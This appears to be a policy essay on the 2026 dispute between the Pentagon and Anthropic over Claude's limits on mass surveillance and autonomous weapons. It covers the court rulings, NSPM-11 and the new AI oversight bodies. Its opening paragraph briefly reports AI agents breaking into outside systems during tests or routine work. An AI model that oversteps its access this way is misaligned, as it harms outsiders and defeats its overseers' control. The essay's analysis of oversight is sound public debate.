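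The most useful figures would show, for each incident, whether the model was on sale, whether its safeguards were on, and whether it was being tested or doing ordinary work. They would also record who noticed the incident, how long that took, and how much harm outsiders suffered. If nearly all the serious cases came from tests with the safeguards off, better-isolated test environments would solve most of the problem, and release rules could handle much of the rest. If agents with normal safeguards also broke into outside systems while doing routine work for the developer, the case for supervising all internal deployment would be much stronger. OpenAI could answer much of this question by publishing that breakdown for the cases it has reported to more than 100 organisations.

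## Who decides how the state uses AI, and who checks the state?

The US government wants to inspect frontier models and also buys them for its military and intelligence agencies. In early 2026, a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic became a public fight over who may limit the government's use of these models.

### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous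 warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked the model and had no technical means of enforcing these two limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its limits with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the limits but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to the armed forces. Or he might treat it as essential to them and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

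Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave those that relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal notice reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the contract, saying "we are very close here".

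### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A 2010 law on buying national-security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
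| Ruling | 27 August 2026, mainly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by 2 to 1 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | A supplier may manipulate a product, even with good motives |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic's criticism | The government did not violate Anthropic's rights |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that a four-page memo by Michael contained the government's entire rationale, and that he wrote it after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael warned in the memo that Anthropic could use "backdoors" to disable Claude during a war. The government later backed away from this claim, because Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining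 argument was that it couldn't trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin ruled that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers but couldn't punish one for its opinions.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, focused instead on Anthropic's conduct. He wrote that the definition of a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that it was enough for the majority that Anthropic trains the model, could in theory supply updates, and had made models that sometimes refused the government's requests. One refusal that the government often cited in California came from the ordinary commercial Claude, which a health agency was using instead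 of the government version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Both rulings can stand because the 2018 law covers manipulation by any person, while the 2010 law requires an adversary. But the broader reading is hard to limit, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests and replaces old models with new versions, so the Pentagon could say much the same about any of them. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, calls the decision troubling because it leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk. The majority also relied on the unresolved contract dispute, which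 narrows the ruling somewhat. A company can therefore protect itself by accepting the Pentagon's terms, but this gives the Pentagon a powerful way to impose them.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). Three cases are little evidence for a forecast, though, and no decision had appeared by 4 December. For now, the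 Pentagon can remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the appeals ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government.

### The best case for each side

The government's best argument is that a supplier must not be able to veto lawful operations. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can do much about a company's usage policy. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

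Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If drones were attacking a ship and a person couldn't respond fast enough, its captain would have no time to call a company in San Francisco. Such automation isn't new. American warships have carried guns that can automatically shoot down missiles since 1980. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its two limits, and Amodei publicly accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions.

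Anthropic's best argument is that a use can be lawful and still be unsafe or untested. A ship's gun that tracks fast objects over open water has a simpler task than a language model choosing targets in a city, which would have to tell a soldier from a farmer. Amodei said Claude could not yet do such work reliably. Many copies of one model may also make the same mistake at once, whereas a thousand soldiers would make different ones. The developer has tested the model and knows a good deal about how it fails, which is a reason to take its warning seriously.

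Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Suppose an analyst needs an hour a month to go through one person's purchases, movements and messages. Watching 100 million people would then take 625,000 analysts, and that expense protects the public even where the law doesn't. If a model could do the same work for $1 a person, the programme would cost $100 million a month, and the public would lose that protection without any legislator voting to remove it.

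As models improve, the argument about weapons may weaken, and good tests could eventually settle it. But the argument about surveillance grows stronger, because better models would make it cheaper to watch everyone.

### Deciding and being right

The two sides may have disagreed less about what is right than about who decides. In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. If so, the Pentagon was refusing to promise a company that it would not do things it had no wish to do.

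Someone can consistently believe that elected governments should decide how armies use AI and that those governments should reject both uses. A reader who is glad that Anthropic refused might feel differently if a company barred the military from using its model to evacuate refugees. Trusting this administration with "any lawful use" would also mean giving the same power to the next one, and Parnell's statement of present intentions binds neither administration.

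Anthropic's limits may therefore have been wise, even if a company shouldn't be the one to settle them permanently. That objection still doesn't justify the blacklist, because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Accepting would have preserved the government's authority without punishing anyone.

### What NSPM-11 and the contract terms change

NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, extended the Pentagon's position to the intelligence agencies. Besides ensuring that no company can disable a system the armed forces rely on, the White House gave these orders:

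- **Contracts.** Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year, and must report each one to two of the president's advisers.
- **Suppliers.** Agencies must speed up the purchase of advanced models from several companies.
- **Weapons.** The Pentagon had until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and must review it every year.
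- **Surveillance.** Agencies may not use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", to censor speech or to embed ideological bias. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance.
- **Secrecy.** A classified annex would cover sensitive matters.

The memorandum's rule on surveillance adds little, because it forbids only what the law or an agency's own rules already forbid. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy organisation EPIC, says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum also states that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court, so someone whom an agency wrongly watched could not sue for a breach of it.

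Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that agencies will turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements. To show what such requirements would change, the table compares the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term with Anthropic's two limits.

| Use | Under Anthropic's limits | Under "any lawful use" |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing foreign intelligence | Allowed | Allowed |
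| Unlawful surveillance of Americans on a large scale | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Profiling millions of Americans from data the state lawfully bought | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A weapon that selects and attacks people by itself | Forbidden | Allowed if it meets the law and Pentagon policy |

The terms differ only in the last two rows, where government lawyers and commanders would decide on the uses instead of the supplier. Directive 3000.09 has long required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wrote the directive and can rewrite it, so under the new term the buyer would partly set its own limits. A company that disagreed could still refuse to sell, but after the blacklist it might expect to lose more than the contract.

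### The bodies now in charge

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a former corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists three vice chairs: Emil Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The members include Vice President Vance, Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff. David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

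The force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, so its report is due on 1 February 2027 if the count starts on 4 October. Under its reported charter, it must also review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents. It can recommend stronger responses, but only under powers that agencies already have, and industry keeps the main responsibility for managing risk. Clayton thinks existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with AI's harms, and he has rejected a pause, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

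The force therefore has no reported power of its own to license a model, stop a release or fine a company. It looks even weaker as a check on the state, because it reports to Trump and Wiles (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026) and its members run the agencies that use AI for war and intelligence. One of its vice chairs wrote the memo against Anthropic that Lin rejected.

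The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. The National Law Review describes its job as coordinating criminal and civil cases that involve AI, recommending priorities and writing guidance for prosecutors. If the task force asks, prosecutors must tell it when they want to open an AI case and before they bring charges. It doesn't appear to have a formal veto over cases, though the notification requirement could slow them down. It can't create new offences or set safety standards. Its stated targets are foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that break the law, so misuse by American agencies is not an obvious part of its work.

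### Concentrated power, public and private

Leicht argued in August 2026 that governments will take control of frontier AI because some of the dangers are real, and that this control could become permanent. Printing spread partly because no state was strong enough to stop it, but AI depends on large data centres, advanced chips and huge investments, all of which a modern state can control. A government with the best models could use them to watch competing developers, track chips, widen its own lead and decide who else gets AI.

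In Leicht's account, this can happen without a plot. Officials let developers know they want a say in security decisions, and developers agree, partly because they fear something worse and partly because their own models alarm them. Officials often reverse part of each emergency measure, but some of it usually remains. Leicht wants to divide the resulting power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside bodies.

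Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. Because the framework for testing models is unpublished, outsiders can't easily tell a real security finding from a political grudge. In the Anthropic case, the company saw the documents behind its designation only after it sued. Once a judge could read them, the central technical claim did not hold up. If officials had based the decision on a classified test, the public might never have learned how weak the evidence was.

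One reply is that private control is concentrated too. Three companies lead the field, and nobody elected their chief executives. Anthropic alone decided in April who could use Mythos. Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" carries weight with anyone who would object to a company with different views holding the same power.

But corporate and state power differ. A company can refuse to sell, raise its prices or spy on its customers, while a government can also arrest people and wage war. Customers can also switch suppliers more easily than citizens can change their government. The greatest danger may come when the two powers combine, and Leicht thinks Washington and the frontier companies already depend on each other so much that they are effectively partners. Despite its faults, the Anthropic dispute showed that a private company could still publicly refuse the government.

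Concern about the Pentagon's response crosses the usual political lines. Dean Ball, the libertarian Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union and a group of retired senior officers joined briefs supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, also did so in a personal capacity.

### How the available checks compare

| Check | What it can do | Main weakness |
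|---|---|---|
| Courts | Cancel an unlawful order | They act after someone sues, and often defer to the government on security |
| Congress | Ban a use, withhold money, compel testimony | The president can veto its bills |
| Published rules | Let outsiders compare what agencies do with what they promised | Agencies can classify or rewrite them |
| Several suppliers | Free the state from dependence on one company | A request that one company refuses can go to the next |
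| Access for outside researchers | Show whether a use is safe | Military systems need clearances and the government's consent |

Courts have done the most so far to check the state, but Lin's final ruling came on the day the six-month phase-out ended. In April the appeals court, reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, had refused to suspend the other designation in the meantime. Anthropic also knew exactly what the government had done to it, whereas people under secret surveillance usually don't know what has been done to them. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to one surveillance programme partly because the plaintiffs couldn't show that it had affected them.

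Congress can act before anyone is harmed. From January 2027, its new Democratic majority can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's signature. It would need two-thirds of both houses to pass a ban over his veto, but it could attach conditions to the military budget, which he would find harder to reject. Congress also needs better information. The 2010 law required Hegseth to notify congressional committees of his decision against Anthropic, but his letters did not describe any milder measures he had considered. Under NSPM-11, reports on exceptions to the contract rules go to the president's advisers, and no one is required to tell Congress.

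Having several suppliers helps the Pentagon more than it helps the public. No single company can then veto the Pentagon's plans, which removes much of the excuse for coercing companies. But if each of five companies had an 80% chance of refusing to take part in an abuse, independently of the others, all five would refuse only 33% of the time, so the state would usually find a willing seller. In February, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

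Outside researchers could help most with judging whether a use is safe. The Pentagon already tests each Claude model before using it, without Anthropic's supervision, and NSPM-11 calls for standard testing methods. Independent experts with clearances could repeat the tests and publish at least how often a model picks the wrong target. Their tests couldn't settle whether the state should watch its citizens, because a surveillance system may be most dangerous when it is perfectly accurate.

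A law on the two disputed uses would probably do more than any company's policy. If Congress banned mass profiling of Americans and required a human decision before a weapon attacks people, "any lawful use" would exclude both disputed uses. The Pentagon would keep its principle that suppliers don't decide how it uses their products, and the limits would apply to every supplier, whether or not it had asked for them. Enforcing the law would still require judges, inspectors and legislators who can see what the agencies do.
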